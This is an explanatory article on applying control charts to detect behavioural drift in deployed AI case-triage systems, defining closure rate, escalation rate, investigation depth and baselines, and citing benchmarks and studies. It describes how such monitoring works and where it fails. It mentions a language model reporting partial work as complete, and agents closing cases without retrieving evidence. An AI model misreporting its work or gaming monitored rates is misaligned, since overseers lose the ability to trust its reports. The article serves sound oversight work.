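# Statistical process control for detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI decision systems

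## What a control chart does and why it suits systems that close or escalate cases

Statistical process control is a set of methods for detecting when a repetitive process has changed. Its main tool is the control chart, which plots a measure of the process over time, with limits that show the range to expect while nothing has changed. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s, and hospitals and service businesses adopted them later. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* (Prins, 2003), a chapter of a US government statistics handbook, describes the method as comparing the present with the past to check that a process has not degraded.

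The same comparison suits AI systems that work through a stream of cases, such as suspicious payments, security warnings, safety reports or medical referrals. The system investigates each case, then either closes it or escalates it to a person. Operators can measure the closure rate (the share of cases it closes), the escalation rate (the share it escalates) and the investigation depth (how much work it does before deciding). Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how the system treats the same kind of case, and it will often shift at least one of these measures.

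### The path of a case

Most cases begin with a simple detector, often a fixed rule, that flags far more events than matter. Somebody then has to look at each one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. An AI agent built on a large language model starts from one flagged event, searches the surrounding logs, and either dismisses the event or sends it to an analyst. Banks do something similar for money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that includes the rule that fired, the surrounding transactions and the customer's risk profile. A case there can also end in continued monitoring without escalation.

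Some of these systems can only recommend an outcome. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out the terms for a financial-crime agent that works each case from end to end, but an analyst must approve its recommendation before anything happens to the case. Operators can still chart the agent's recommendations, and unlike operators of a system that closes cases by itself, they also get a human verdict on every case.

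The example throughout is an invented system of the second sort. It receives 1,000 cases a day, escalates 80 of them (8%) and closes the other 920. It makes an average of 12 evidence checks per case, each a single look at a source such as a log or a customer's history. Its escalation rate is close to those of real agent designs on test data, where the five existing approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of cases.

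### Why operators watch behaviour

An operator would prefer to chart the share of decisions that were correct, but it takes time to find out which ones were. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains days or weeks later, and clinical outcomes may take months or years to appear. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and the arrival of its true outcome the blind period.

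For systems that close cases, missing outcomes are a worse problem than late ones, because a person judges an escalated case, while a closed one, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may get no further review. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outdated and biased accuracy figures. A figure based on the outcomes received so far is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the system's decision and the true outcome. It is biased if the system's own decision determines which outcomes come to light, and waiting longer does not remove that bias.

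In the example, reviewers give verdicts on 80 cases a day and hear nothing about the other 920 unless a victim comes forward. Suppose the system begins to close doubtful cases that it used to escalate. Some of these will be false closures, cases it should have passed to a person. The reviewers now see only the more obvious cases, so they may well confirm a larger share of escalations. That share is the only measure of accuracy available that week, so the system would appear to have improved.

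The rates are available without delay. At the end of each day, the operator can see from the logs that the system escalated 50 cases when it usually escalates 80, or made 7 checks per case when it usually makes 12. Ordinary software monitoring would not detect these changes, because it tracks things such as response time and error counts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that a machine learning system can stay available and return valid responses while its decisions get worse. However, a rate is only a stand-in for correctness, and it can hold steady while the decisions behind it go wrong.

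### Common causes and special causes

The number of escalations will not be exactly 80 every day. It might be 74 on Monday and 91 on Tuesday even when nothing is wrong, and an operator who investigates every such change will waste a lot of effort and may do harm. Engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system, had met this problem by 1920. They found that adjusting a process after each defect made its output more variable. In 1924 their colleague Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart as a way to tell which changes need a response.

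Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter in a process running as usual, and it comes from many small influences that are not useful to investigate individually. Special-cause variation, also called assignable-cause variation, comes from something new that an investigator has a fair chance of finding. In the example system, chance variation in which cases arrive on a given day is a common cause. Special causes would include a vendor replacing the underlying language model, an edit to the system's instructions, or a log source failing so that searches come back empty.

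A control chart turns the distinction between common-cause and special-cause variation into a rule. A centre line marks the average of the measure, with control limits on either side, usually three standard errors away. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a plotted point. Points between the limits are treated as common-cause variation, while a point outside them raises an alarm because a special cause is likely and somebody should look for it. The alarm does not identify the cause or correct anything. If each of the 1,000 daily cases were an independent draw with an 8% chance of escalation, the daily count would stay between about 54 and 106 on nearly every day, so a count of 91 would need no action but a count of 125 would raise an alarm. Real daily counts usually vary more than this, and an operator who ignores the extra variation will get too many alarms.

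Operators use a control chart in two main phases. In the baseline phase (Phase I), the operator checks that the process was stable over a past period, removes points with a known special cause, and estimates the centre line and limits from the rest. In the monitoring phase (Phase II), the operator plots each new point as it comes and compares it with those limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, add an earlier phase for choosing and checking the measures and a later one for maintaining the chart. They complain that research papers concentrate on Phase II, although most of the learning about a process happens in Phase I.

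No practical choice of limits removes all false alarms. Charts are usually judged by their average run length, the average number of points plotted before an alarm, which should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. If each point independently has the same probability p of falling outside the limits, the average run length is 1/p. For a measure that follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, three-standard-error limits give p = 0.0027 and an average run length of about 370 points, or roughly one false alarm a year on a chart with one point a day. If the example system's escalation rate rose from 8% to 10% and stayed there, then on the same simple assumptions the daily rate would exceed the upper limit on about 28% of days, and the operator would wait three or four days on average for an alarm.

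The figure of 370 assumes that points are independent and normally distributed. Shewhart relied on a weaker guarantee: whatever the distribution, at most one point in nine from a stable process can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider normality a sometimes useful approximation during monitoring but the wrong assumption for a first look at baseline data.

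### Limits and targets

Control limits are calculated from the system's past behaviour and show what it usually does, whereas targets are set by people deciding what it ought to do. A target might be a rule that the system must never close a certain type of case, or a ceiling of 100 escalations a day because the review team can handle no more. If the team draws that ceiling on the chart as a control limit, the chart will raise alarms on days of ordinary variation, and people will start adjusting a system that has not changed.

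A system can also stay within its control limits and perform badly. In the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built from recorded network data, 225 of 1,247 cases (18%) belonged to a real attack. An agent that escalates at most 14% of cases must miss over a fifth of those attacks, even if it never escalates a harmless case. The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of them. This was a benchmark, not a live deployment, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If an operator had used any of the five as the baseline, the chart would have shown a stable process for as long as the agent kept missing attacks at the same rate.

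A control chart can also raise an alarm when a system improves. If better instructions lift the escalation rate from 8% to 11% and the system catches more fraud as a result, the alarm is correct because the behaviour changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is welcome. The chart compares later decisions with those in the baseline period, so somebody also has to check the quality of the baseline decisions before accepting them as the standard.

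### Drift, case mix and accuracy

An alarm on the escalation rate has at least two possible explanations, and only one of them is behavioural drift. The other is a change in case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case that arrive in a period. The overall rate is a weighted average,

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …,

where each w is the share of one kind of case in the day's arrivals and each e is the escalation rate for that kind. Case mix changes the w's, and behavioural drift changes the e's.

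Suppose 90% of the example's cases are routine and 10% are complex, and the system escalates 5% of the routine cases and 35% of the complex ones. That gives 45 + 35 = 80 escalations a day. If the complex share doubles to 20%, the total rises to 40 + 70 = 110, although the system treats each kind of case as before. If instead the mix stays the same but the system begins to handle complex cases like routine ones, escalating 5% of both, the total drops to 50, and 30 complex cases a day that used to reach a person no longer do. A chart of the overall rate would probably signal a change in both situations, and the operator would need the rate for each kind of case to tell which change had occurred.

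The formula does not include the true outcome of a case, so accuracy can fall while every w and every e stays the same. This can happen, for instance, when fraudsters find a method that looks like normal spending and the system keeps closing such cases as before. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift, a change in the relation between what a system can observe and what is true. Behavioural drift is a change in the system itself, which may not reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it. Solozobov injected several kinds of change into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored them without using the outcomes. The monitoring caught every change that involved the transactions' observable features. It missed concept drift that left those features unchanged, as theory predicts for any method that does not use outcomes.

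### How the method reached AI

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, proposed that hospitals set up units to maintain their algorithms with the quality-control tools they already used in patient care. They applied Shewhart's distinction to these algorithms. If a program forecasts blood pressure to within 5 mmHg 95% of the time, as its maker specifies, its remaining errors are common-cause variation. A new hospital guideline on treating low blood pressure is a special cause, because it changes the link between medication and later readings. For outcomes that arrive late, they suggested using an earlier substitute, so that a hospital could check a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. In their simulated example, the patient population and the relation between inputs and outcome both changed at the thirtieth patient,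 and the alarm came five patients later.

Those algorithms were mostly "locked" because US rules at the time did not allow changes to them after approval, so the model stayed the same while the hospital around it changed. With AI agents, the system's own behaviour can change. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that run supply chains and write that statistical process control now has to deal with agents "whose behavior can drift with prompts, context windows, and upstream data". The same agent may act differently because of its instructions, the text it has in view, or the data that other systems feed it. They call process control a useful template for autonomous systems in general, meaning continuous measurement, calibrated alarms and responses fixed in advance, such as a switch to a more cautious mode or to human review. The paper is conceptual and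 does not test the proposal. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) have since extended Shewhart's charts to groups of interacting agents, again in simulation.

After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that propose a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested theirs offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The argument for using control charts on systems that close and escalate cases therefore rests mainly on the charts' long record in other fields, proposals from clinical AI, and simulations.

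## Defining closure rate, escalation rate and investigation depth

To chart a rate, a team must decide which cases go into the numerator and the denominator, which date to assign each case, and how long a period each point covers. Published definitions often leave some of these choices open. Radiant Security's *SOC Metrics*, a vendor's guide for security teams, defines the closure rate as resolved incidents divided by reported incidents within a period, but does not specify which date places an incident in that period. If a team uses the resolution date and clears a backlog, it can resolve more incidents in a week than are reported, which pushes its closure rate above 100%.

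The definitions below rule that out by following each day's arrivals for a fixed time, here 24 hours.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Cases the system passed to a person within 24 hours of arrival | All cases that arrived that day |
| Closure rate | Cases the system ended within 24 hours without passing them to a person | All cases that arrived that day |
| Undecided rate | Cases with neither outcome after 24 hours | All cases that arrived that day |
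| Mean depth | Evidence checks made on the cases decided within 24 hours | Number of cases decided within 24 hours |

Each case is time-stamped when it enters the system's queue, and each plotted point covers one day of arrivals. Only the system's first decision counts. If someone reopens a closed case a week later, the original closure stays in the data and the reopening counts towards a separate measure, the share of a day's closures that people reopen within, say, 30 days. Cases that the system crashed on or never started stay in the denominator. If a fault makes the system crash on its hardest cases and the operator drops them, the chart shows only a fall in escalations. Keeping them in also reveals a rise in the undecided rate, which points towards the cause.

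The operator also has to decide whose decision to count. The financial-crime agent in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* can only recommend an outcome, so its chart should use the recommendation before an analyst changes it. Otherwise the chart mixes the agent's behaviour with the analyst's. The same paper describes a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring cases itself and records its reasons, but must escalate any case that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. A week with more restricted-security cases than usual would raise that agent's escalation rate even if its judgement had not changed.

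Forced escalations are also common in clinical designs. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rule files for AI agents and gives the example of an assistant that sorts patients by urgency and must escalate whenever a vital sign is missing. A broken data feed would therefore increase escalations within the hour. The assistant logs the identifier of the rule behind each decision, so an operator can separate forced escalations from discretionary ones. The more informative rate for detecting behavioural drift is discretionary escalations divided by the number of cases where no rule forced an escalation.

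### When a second rate adds information

If every case ends in either closure or escalation, one rate determines the other. If E of N cases escalate, the closure rate is 1 − E/N. The two rates have the same standard error, so their charts are mirror images. In the example system, limits of 54 and 106 escalations out of 1,000 correspond to limits of 946 and 894 closures. Both charts raise alarms on the same days, so the operator needs only one.

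A system with three possible outcomes needs two charts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, whose method has so far run only on synthetic data, lets the system dismiss a money-laundering case, keep the customer under watch, or escalate. Suppose the example system works this way and on a normal day escalates 80 cases, watches 60 and closes 860. If it begins to watch 100 cases a day that it used to close, the split becomes 80, 160 and 760, and a chart of the escalation rate stays flat. If it instead watches 30 cases a day that it used to escalate, the split becomes 50, 90 and 860, and the closure chart stays flat even though those 30 cases no longer reach a person. In general, k outcomes need k − 1 charts. Since watching a case only postpones the decision, the operator should also track how many cases are still under watch after a month.

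Timeouts can inflate the escalation rate. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisory layer for AI agents that coordinate hospital work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. If the facility does not acknowledge a referral within four hours, the software escalates the case to a case manager. A slow week at the facility would make the agent look more cautious unless the log separates timeouts from escalations that the agent chose.

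One supervisory layer gives one of four verdicts on each action an agent proposes: approve, revise, veto or escalate. Its designers monitor the mix of verdicts with a single number, the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where each p is the share of one verdict. H is low when one verdict dominates and high when the verdicts are evenly spread. This requires fewer charts than tracking each share, but H doesn't show which verdict has which share. If vetoes fell from 15% to 5% while escalations rose from 5% to 15%, and the other shares stayed the same, H would not change, but charts of the separate shares would show both movements.

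### Which date a case belongs to

Rates calculated from the decisions made each day are accurate while volumes are steady, but become distorted when volumes change if some outcomes take longer than others. Suppose the example system closes cases within minutes, but half of its escalations need an overnight search and are not decided until the next morning. By midnight, Monday's 1,000 arrivals have produced 920 closures and 40 escalations. The escalation rate among decided cases is 4.2%, about half the true rate of 8%.

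On an ordinary day, 40 late escalations from the day before make up the difference. If arrivals double to 2,000 on Tuesday and return to 1,000 on Wednesday, Tuesday's decisions consist of 1,840 closures, 80 same-day escalations and 40 left over from Monday, so the escalation rate is 120/1,960 = 6.1%. Wednesday's consist of 920 closures, 40 same-day escalations and 80 left over from Tuesday, so the rate is 120/1,040 = 11.5%. The upper control limit for that many cases is about 10.5%, so Wednesday raises an alarm although the system treated every case in the same way. Similarly, on the day a slow log source starts to delay the remaining escalations, the rate by decision date dips, and the system appears to have become more likely to close cases.

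Grouping cases by arrival and waiting a fixed time removes both errors, but each point appears later. The right wait depends on the system. Tsegai and colleagues designed an agent that took 12.7 seconds per case on average, so an hour would be ample. The hospital tasks that Wu and colleagues list run from minutes to days and would need a longer wait. The wait should be long enough for nearly every case in the baseline to have reached a decision. If the undecided rate then rises, the operator knows that the two main rates for those days are incomplete.

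The grouping period is a separate choice. Wu and colleagues use a rolling window of seven days by default and shorten it for busy hospital units, while Mavračić sets targets over 30 days. A longer period makes the figure steadier but delays the warning. Consecutive daily points in a rolling seven-day window share six days of data, so control limits that assume the points are independent will be misleading.

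### What to count as depth

Investigation depth has no natural unit. An operator could measure it in tool calls (requests to a search tool or database), distinct evidence sources, reasoning steps, elapsed time, or required checks completed. *AI Metrics in the SOC*, a forum post for people who run security operations centres, recommends tracking the completeness, depth and time of AI analysis without defining any of them.

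Tool calls are the easiest measure of investigation depth to log, but the count includes searches that found nothing. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of real attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches they compared, 1,148 closures followed investigations that retrieved no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up almost the same share of the whole benchmark, so a case closed this way was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Extra calls were sometimes a sign that the investigation was going badly. The same agent escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results.

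A count of searches that returned records is therefore better than a count of all searches, but it can still mislead. When Tsegai and colleagues tried their own agent on a second set of recorded attacks, it missed one. Its search had returned a single record, the event that had opened the case.

Counting distinct evidence sources prevents repetition from inflating the figure, because ten searches of the same log count as one. However, the count does not distinguish a glance from a thorough search, or show whether the system consulted the right source.

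The number of reasoning steps and the volume of generated text are weaker measures of investigation depth, because a language model can produce a lot of both without learning anything new about the case. One of the five approaches reviewed its own decisions before finishing. The review changed 95 decisions, 74 of them without retrieving a new record, and 79 of the changes made a correct decision wrong. Approaches with similar text volumes also had very different miss rates. One used about 33,400 tokens (word fragments) per case and missed 70.2% of attacks, while the agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed used about 33,900 and missed 3.1%.

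Elapsed time mostly reflects the speed of the language model. In a bench test by Wu and colleagues with 32 simultaneous users, the model call took a median of 26.8 seconds, while gathering context and checking the proposal took well under a tenth of a second. If a chart used elapsed time to measure depth, a faster model would make every investigation look shallower, and heavy load at the model's provider would make it look deeper.

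The last option is a list of required checks. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, an article on users of the AI vendor Dropzone's product, advises security teams to write down the expected investigative steps for each type of case and monitor the share completed. Its own list had seven steps. This measure is the closest to what an operator cares about, which is whether the system did the work the case needed. But because people write the list in advance, it may lack a check that a new kind of fraud requires. The system can also complete every listed check carelessly.

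Whichever measure an operator uses, the count should come from the tool logs, not from the system's written account of its work. Wu and colleagues warn that a language model can write as if a task were complete when nothing has happened. They planted cases of partial work reported as complete in transactions built from synthetic patient records, and their rule-based checks caught these at least 99% of the time. They designed the faults around their own checks, so the figure does not show how often the checks would catch such errors in practice.

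For most systems, it is reasonable to log all of these quantities but chart only the number of checks that returned evidence and the share of required checks completed.

### An average that hides shallow cases

The mean depth can stay the same while the system stops investigating many of its cases properly. Suppose the example system used to make 12 evidence checks on every case, but after an update it makes only 4 on one fifth of the cases and 14 on the rest. The daily total is 200 × 4 + 800 × 14 = 12,000 checks, so the mean over 1,000 cases is still 12. The median has risen to 14, so an operator who switched from the mean to the median would conclude that investigations had become more thorough.

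Other numbers give the same result. If a share q of cases falls to a checks each and the rest rise to b checks each, the mean stays at 12 whenever qa + (1 − q)b = 12. For example, when 10% of cases fall to 3 checks, the others need to rise only to 13. An agent with a fixed budget of time or tool calls could drift this way if it began to run fewer checks on cases that looked easy and more on the others.

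A better measure counts the shallow cases directly:

shallow-closure share = closures with fewer than m checks ÷ all closures.

With a minimum m of 8 checks, the share of closures below the minimum is 200/920 = 21.7% if all 200 thin investigations end in closure. If they escalate at the usual 8%, 184 end in closure and the share is 184/920 = 20%. Both figures are far above the upper control limit, which would be about 3.4% with 920 closures a day even if 2% of closures fell below the minimum in ordinary weeks. The chart would therefore quickly detect a much smaller change. A chart of the spread would also show the change, since the standard deviation of depth in the example rises from 0 to 4, but it is harder to interpret because a few unusually long investigations could also increase the spread.

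The minimum investigation depth should differ by type of case, because four checks may be plenty for a routine card payment and far too few for a network of shell companies. The list of required checks is a good starting point. If there is no list, reviewers can read a sample of closed cases and judge at what depth the reasons for closing become weak. For the benchmark agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied, even a minimum of one returned record would have identified the 1,148 closures made without any returned record.

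### Closed and escalated cases need separate depth charts

A closed case may get no further review, so it should be investigated at least as deeply as an escalated one. In the benchmark, four of the five approaches retrieved less evidence before closing a case than before escalating it. One of them averaged 2.84 successful searches before a closure and 3.66 before an escalation. The five approaches made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before closing as before escalating.

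Tsegai and colleagues designed their agent to require stronger evidence for closing a case than for escalating one. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before closing a case, 2.27 before escalating one, and 4.3 overall. The overall average depends on the mix of outcomes. If attacks became more common and the escalation rate rose from 18.4% to 30%, the average would fall to about 4.0, even though the agent investigated each kind of case exactly as before. Separate charts for closed and escalated cases would both stay level.

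If depth is charted separately for closures and escalations, a case that changes outcome also changes chart. Suppose the example system made an average of 12 checks per closure and 20 on each of 30 doubtful cases that it escalated. If it closed those 30 cases instead, the mean depth of closures would rise from 12 to about 12.3, making closures look slightly more thorough even though they had become less safe. The operator should read the depth charts together with the escalation rate, which would have dropped from 8% to 5%.

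A fall in depth isn't always a problem either. A new tool might return in one search what used to take three, or better instructions might lead the system straight to the decisive log. Of the five benchmark approaches, the one with the smallest allowance, three tool calls, caught the most attacks, and one allowed ten calls caught the fewest. The extra detail in the other measures helps explain a fall in depth. If the system makes fewer tool calls but still completes the required checks and its searches still return evidence, it has probably become more efficient. If it also completes a smaller share of the required checks, it is probably doing less of the work.

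### Splitting the charts without making the groups too small

An overall rate can hide a change that affects only one type of case or one group of customers, so operators will want separate charts for the groups that matter. Wu and colleagues plan to compare completion by patients' language, insurance and site, and to grant an agent autonomy separately for each combination of task type, workflow version and hospital unit. Charting by system version requires a clear definition of a version. *Agent Reliability Profiles* counts the model, the software around it, its policy settings, tools, credentials and operating environment as parts of a deployment's identity. Every case record should carry an identifier that changes when any of these does, because an edit to a tool can alter behaviour as much as a new model can.

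How far to split depends on the number of cases. With three-standard-error limits, the lower limit for a rate p based on n cases is

p − 3√(p(1 − p)/n),

and this is above zero only if n is greater than 9(1 − p)/p. Below that number, no fall in the rate can cross the lower limit, even if the system stops escalating altogether. For an escalation rate of 8%, each point needs at least 104 cases. For a rate of 2% it needs more than 441, and for the complex cases in the example, which escalate at 35%, it needs only 17. These are minimums for detecting any fall at all, and an operator who wants to notice modest changes needs several times as many.

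Suppose one customer group accounts for 50 of the example's daily cases. A daily chart of its escalation rate could never signal a fall, but a weekly chart with 350 cases per point would have limits of about 3.7% and 12.3%. The operator could also merge the group with a similar one. Charting depth requires fewer cases than charting a low rate. If the number of checks per case has a standard deviation of 3, the mean of 50 cases has limits of about 10.7 and 13.3 around a centre line of 12, so a daily chart of depth is practical.

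Crossing every split with every other leaves few cases in each combination. Five case types, four customer groups and two versions make 40 combinations, with an average of 25 cases a day in each. Splitting one way at a time needs only 11 groups, and fewer charts mean fewer false alarms. The operator can keep the full breakdown for finding the source of a change after an alarm. The one-way groups can still differ in case mix, which a baseline has to adjust for. Comparing the old and new versions doesn't need this adjustment if the operator assigns cases to them at random, because both then receive the same mix on the same day.

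### What published systems measure

The design by Wu and colleagues also monitors closure rates, but defines closure differently. A coordination task closes when it reaches a documented end, such as a nursing facility accepting the patient or staff recording another arrangement. A case that went to a person along the way can still close, so the rate measures completion and could rise because staff had become quicker. The design compares the figures it monitors with a baseline for each hospital unit to detect lasting departures. So far, its developers have calculated these figures only from past records.

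Mavračić defines escalation precision as the share of escalations that clinicians later judge to have been warranted, and sets a target of 90% over 30 days. This is a useful check on wasted effort, but a system can also reach the target by closing cases it should escalate. Suppose 64 of the example's 80 daily escalations are warranted, a precision of 80%. If the system stops escalating its 30 most doubtful cases, 16 of which were warranted, then 48 of the remaining 50 are warranted. Precision rises to 96%, but 16 more cases a day become false closures. Precision should therefore be reported together with the escalation rate. Mavračić also sets a target of 15 minutes for the median time until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case. This time depends as much on the clinicians' workload as on the AI system.

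Accounts of live deployments tend to report business results. *Bian Que* (2026) describes agents that help run online services and gives figures from six months of production. The number of warnings fell by 75%, and the average time to fix a problem fell by more than half. Diagnoses were correct 80% of the time and arrived within five minutes 95% of the time. These figures are useful to an operator, but they do not include how often the agents closed or escalated a case, or how much evidence they consulted first.

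As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a live system whose operators chart closure rate, escalation rate and investigation depth together. The nearest match is AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, which advises operators to record how many rounds of reasoning an agent uses, which tools it selects, and its escalation and task completion rates. It doesn't define the numerator or denominator of either rate, and a completed task may have ended in either closure or escalation.

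## Building the baseline

The baseline supplies a chart's centre line and limits. To build it, the operator chooses a period when one known version of the system was running, audits a sample of its decisions from that period, and plots the results. The operator then removes only the points that have a documented cause and estimates the centre and spread from the rest. A mistake at any step later causes too many alarms or too few.

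### One known version

If the system changed during the baseline, the limits describe a mixture of two versions. Suppose the example system escalated 7% of its cases before an edit to its instructions and 9% afterwards. Over two equal periods the average is 8%, which neither version produces. Limits based on the spread of the daily rates would run from about 4% to 12%. That is wider than the range of about 5.4% to 10.6% for a single version with a rate of 8%, so the chart would miss many real changes.

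The version identifier on each case record shows when the model, the tools or the settings changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists the retrieval system and user feedback as sources of drift, so the operator should check that these stayed the same too. A stable baseline is harder to establish for systems that remember earlier cases. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, control limits set from an early period produced repeated false alarms while agents with memory kept learning. An operator can freeze such a system's memory and treat each later update to the memory as a new version.

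### Auditing the decisions

A stable system can still make bad decisions, so the operator should audit the period before accepting it as the baseline. The operator should draw a random sample of closures, mix in some escalated cases, and give them all to reviewers who cannot see what the system decided.

Sample size limits what the audit can establish. If reviewers find no false closures among 300, the true share could still be as high as 1% (the 95% confidence bound is about 3/n), which for the example system would be nine a day. If they find six, the share could be between 0.7% and 4.3%, or 7 to 40 false closures a day. But a small audit is enough to expose a very bad baseline. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, roughly 8% to 15% of the cases that the five existing approaches closed were attacks, so a sample of 100 closures would typically have contained about ten attacks.

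### Plotting the period and removing points

Next, the operator plots the period in time order with provisional limits and investigates every point outside them. Suppose the baseline has 60 days and the upper limit is 106 escalations a day. On day 17 the example system escalated 131 cases, and the log shows that the customer database was offline for four hours, so the operator can remove that day. On day 41 the system escalated 110 cases and nobody can find a reason, so that day stays in. Even a stable process has about a 15% chance of producing at least one point outside the limits over 60 days.

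Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that removing valid data biases the estimates, and the bias can be large. If an operator drops every day more than two standard deviations from the mean, a stable, normally distributed measure loses about one day in 22. The recalculated limits are then 12% narrower, and false alarms occur on average every 120 points or so instead of every 370. They also advise against transforming the data before this check. Investigation depth is often skewed by a few very long investigations, and taking logarithms to make it look normal can hide informative outliers.

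The centre line for the escalation rate is the total number of escalations divided by the total number of cases. The operator can then calculate the spread with the binomial formula, using only the centre line and the case volume. Mean depth has no such formula, so the operator has to estimate its spread from the data.

### How estimation error changes the false-alarm rate

The estimates depend on which days happened to fall in the baseline. A standard deviation estimated from 25 daily points is typically wrong by about 14%, and the operator cannot tell from the baseline alone whether it is too high or too low. With an accurate estimate, limits set at three standard deviations raise a false alarm about every 370 days. An estimate 14% too low shortens that to about 100 days. An estimate 14% too high lengthens it to about 1,600 days but makes the chart much slower to detect a real change.

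In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations over time. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 past observations and aimed for an average run length of 100. The true average run length reached 100 in only about half of the trials and was below 50 in more than a fifth.

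Their remedy is the bootstrap, which treats the baseline as the true distribution and draws new samples from it. For each new sample, they calculate the threshold an operator with only that sample would choose and compare it with the threshold actually needed. They then raise the original threshold enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the samples. In their simulations, the adjusted chart reached the intended run length about 90% of the time and detected real changes only slightly later.

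Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, use two loops, one inside the other. Their chart monitors a predictive model through its score vectors, which measure how far each case would pull the model's fitted parameters and in which direction. The vectors average zero over the training data, so a lasting departure from zero suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. They set the limit in four steps:

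1. In the outer loop, they redraw a sample of the same size from the training data and refit the model. Repeating this shows how much the model depends on which cases it happened to learn from.
2. Each redrawn sample leaves out about 37% of the original cases. These stand in for future data.
3. In the inner loop, they draw many simulated future streams from the left-out cases and calculate the charted statistic for each.
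4. They pool the results of both loops and place the limit at the value that only the desired share of them exceeds.

A single loop would account only for the variation in future cases, so it would set the limit too low. Two loops without further adjustment would set it too high, because the left-out cases are a small sample whose average differs from the true average. Wu and Apley derive a correction for this, without which the variance would eventually be about 25% too large under the settings of their first example.

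That example had 2,000 training cases and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 points (0.1%). The bootstrapped limit gave a false-alarm rate close to the target. An older method, which fits the model on half of the data and sets the limit from the other half, gave a rate above 6%. It generally needs at least 10,000 cases in the second half to be accurate at this target.

This method handles cases one at a time and assumes they are independent, so an operator cannot apply it unchanged to a daily escalation rate. The two loops still work if the operator redraws whole days or weeks, so that cases that varied together stay together. However, a short baseline contains few extreme days, and Gandy and Kvaløy advise simulating from a fitted distribution for charts that react to single extreme points. For a normally distributed measure and a target of 0.27%, the operator can calculate the limits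 exactly. They are about 3.4 estimated standard deviations with 25 baseline days and about 3.2 with 60.

Wider limits delay detection. If the example system's escalation rate rose from 8% to 10%, limits at 3.4 standard deviations would raise an alarm on about 16% of days instead of 28%, so the average wait would be six days instead of three or four.

### How long the baseline should be

Published advice recommends far shorter baselines than the estimation error implies are needed. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) simulated charts of a 5% rate with 300 items per point to find how many baseline points would keep the average run length from varying by chance between operators by more than about 10% of the intended figure. With 50 points, the variation was 35%.

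| Source of the figure | Baseline points | Time at one point a day |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's guidance for AI agents | 14 to 28 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Usual advice for control charts | 20 to 25 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Simulation, simple binomial limits | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| Simulation, limits corrected for extra variation between days | 5,000 | 13.7 years |

Few AI systems will keep the same version for 2.7 years. Higher volume does not solve the problem either, because it narrows the control limits and reduces the error in the centre line by the same proportion. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept that the necessary baselines are generally "impractically large".

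The two to four weeks that AWS recommends are therefore enough to start a chart, but not enough to trust its nominal false-alarm rate. About 60 days of data, with control limits widened for estimation error, is a reasonable compromise. Unlike a factory, the operator of an AI system can also run the current version on archived cases from earlier months. This works only if the logs and records the system searches can be restored to their state at the time of each case.

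### Weekly patterns, seasons and changing volume

A baseline needs to contain several repetitions of any regular cycle. Suppose the example system receives 1,200 cases on each weekday and escalates 7.5% of them, but receives 500 on each weekend day and escalates 11%. The overall rate is still 8%. With a single centre line, the upper limit for 500 cases is 11.6%, and about a third of weekend days would exceed it. The weekend rate could also fall from 11% to 7.5% without raising an alarm. Separate centre lines for weekdays and weekends solve both problems, as does a chart with one point a week.

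When daily volume varies, each day's limits need to be calculated from that day's number of cases. With a centre line of 8%, a day with 2,000 cases has limits of 6.2% and 9.8%, and a day with 400 has limits of 3.9% and 12.1%. Limits based on the average volume would produce too many alarms on quiet days and too few on busy days.

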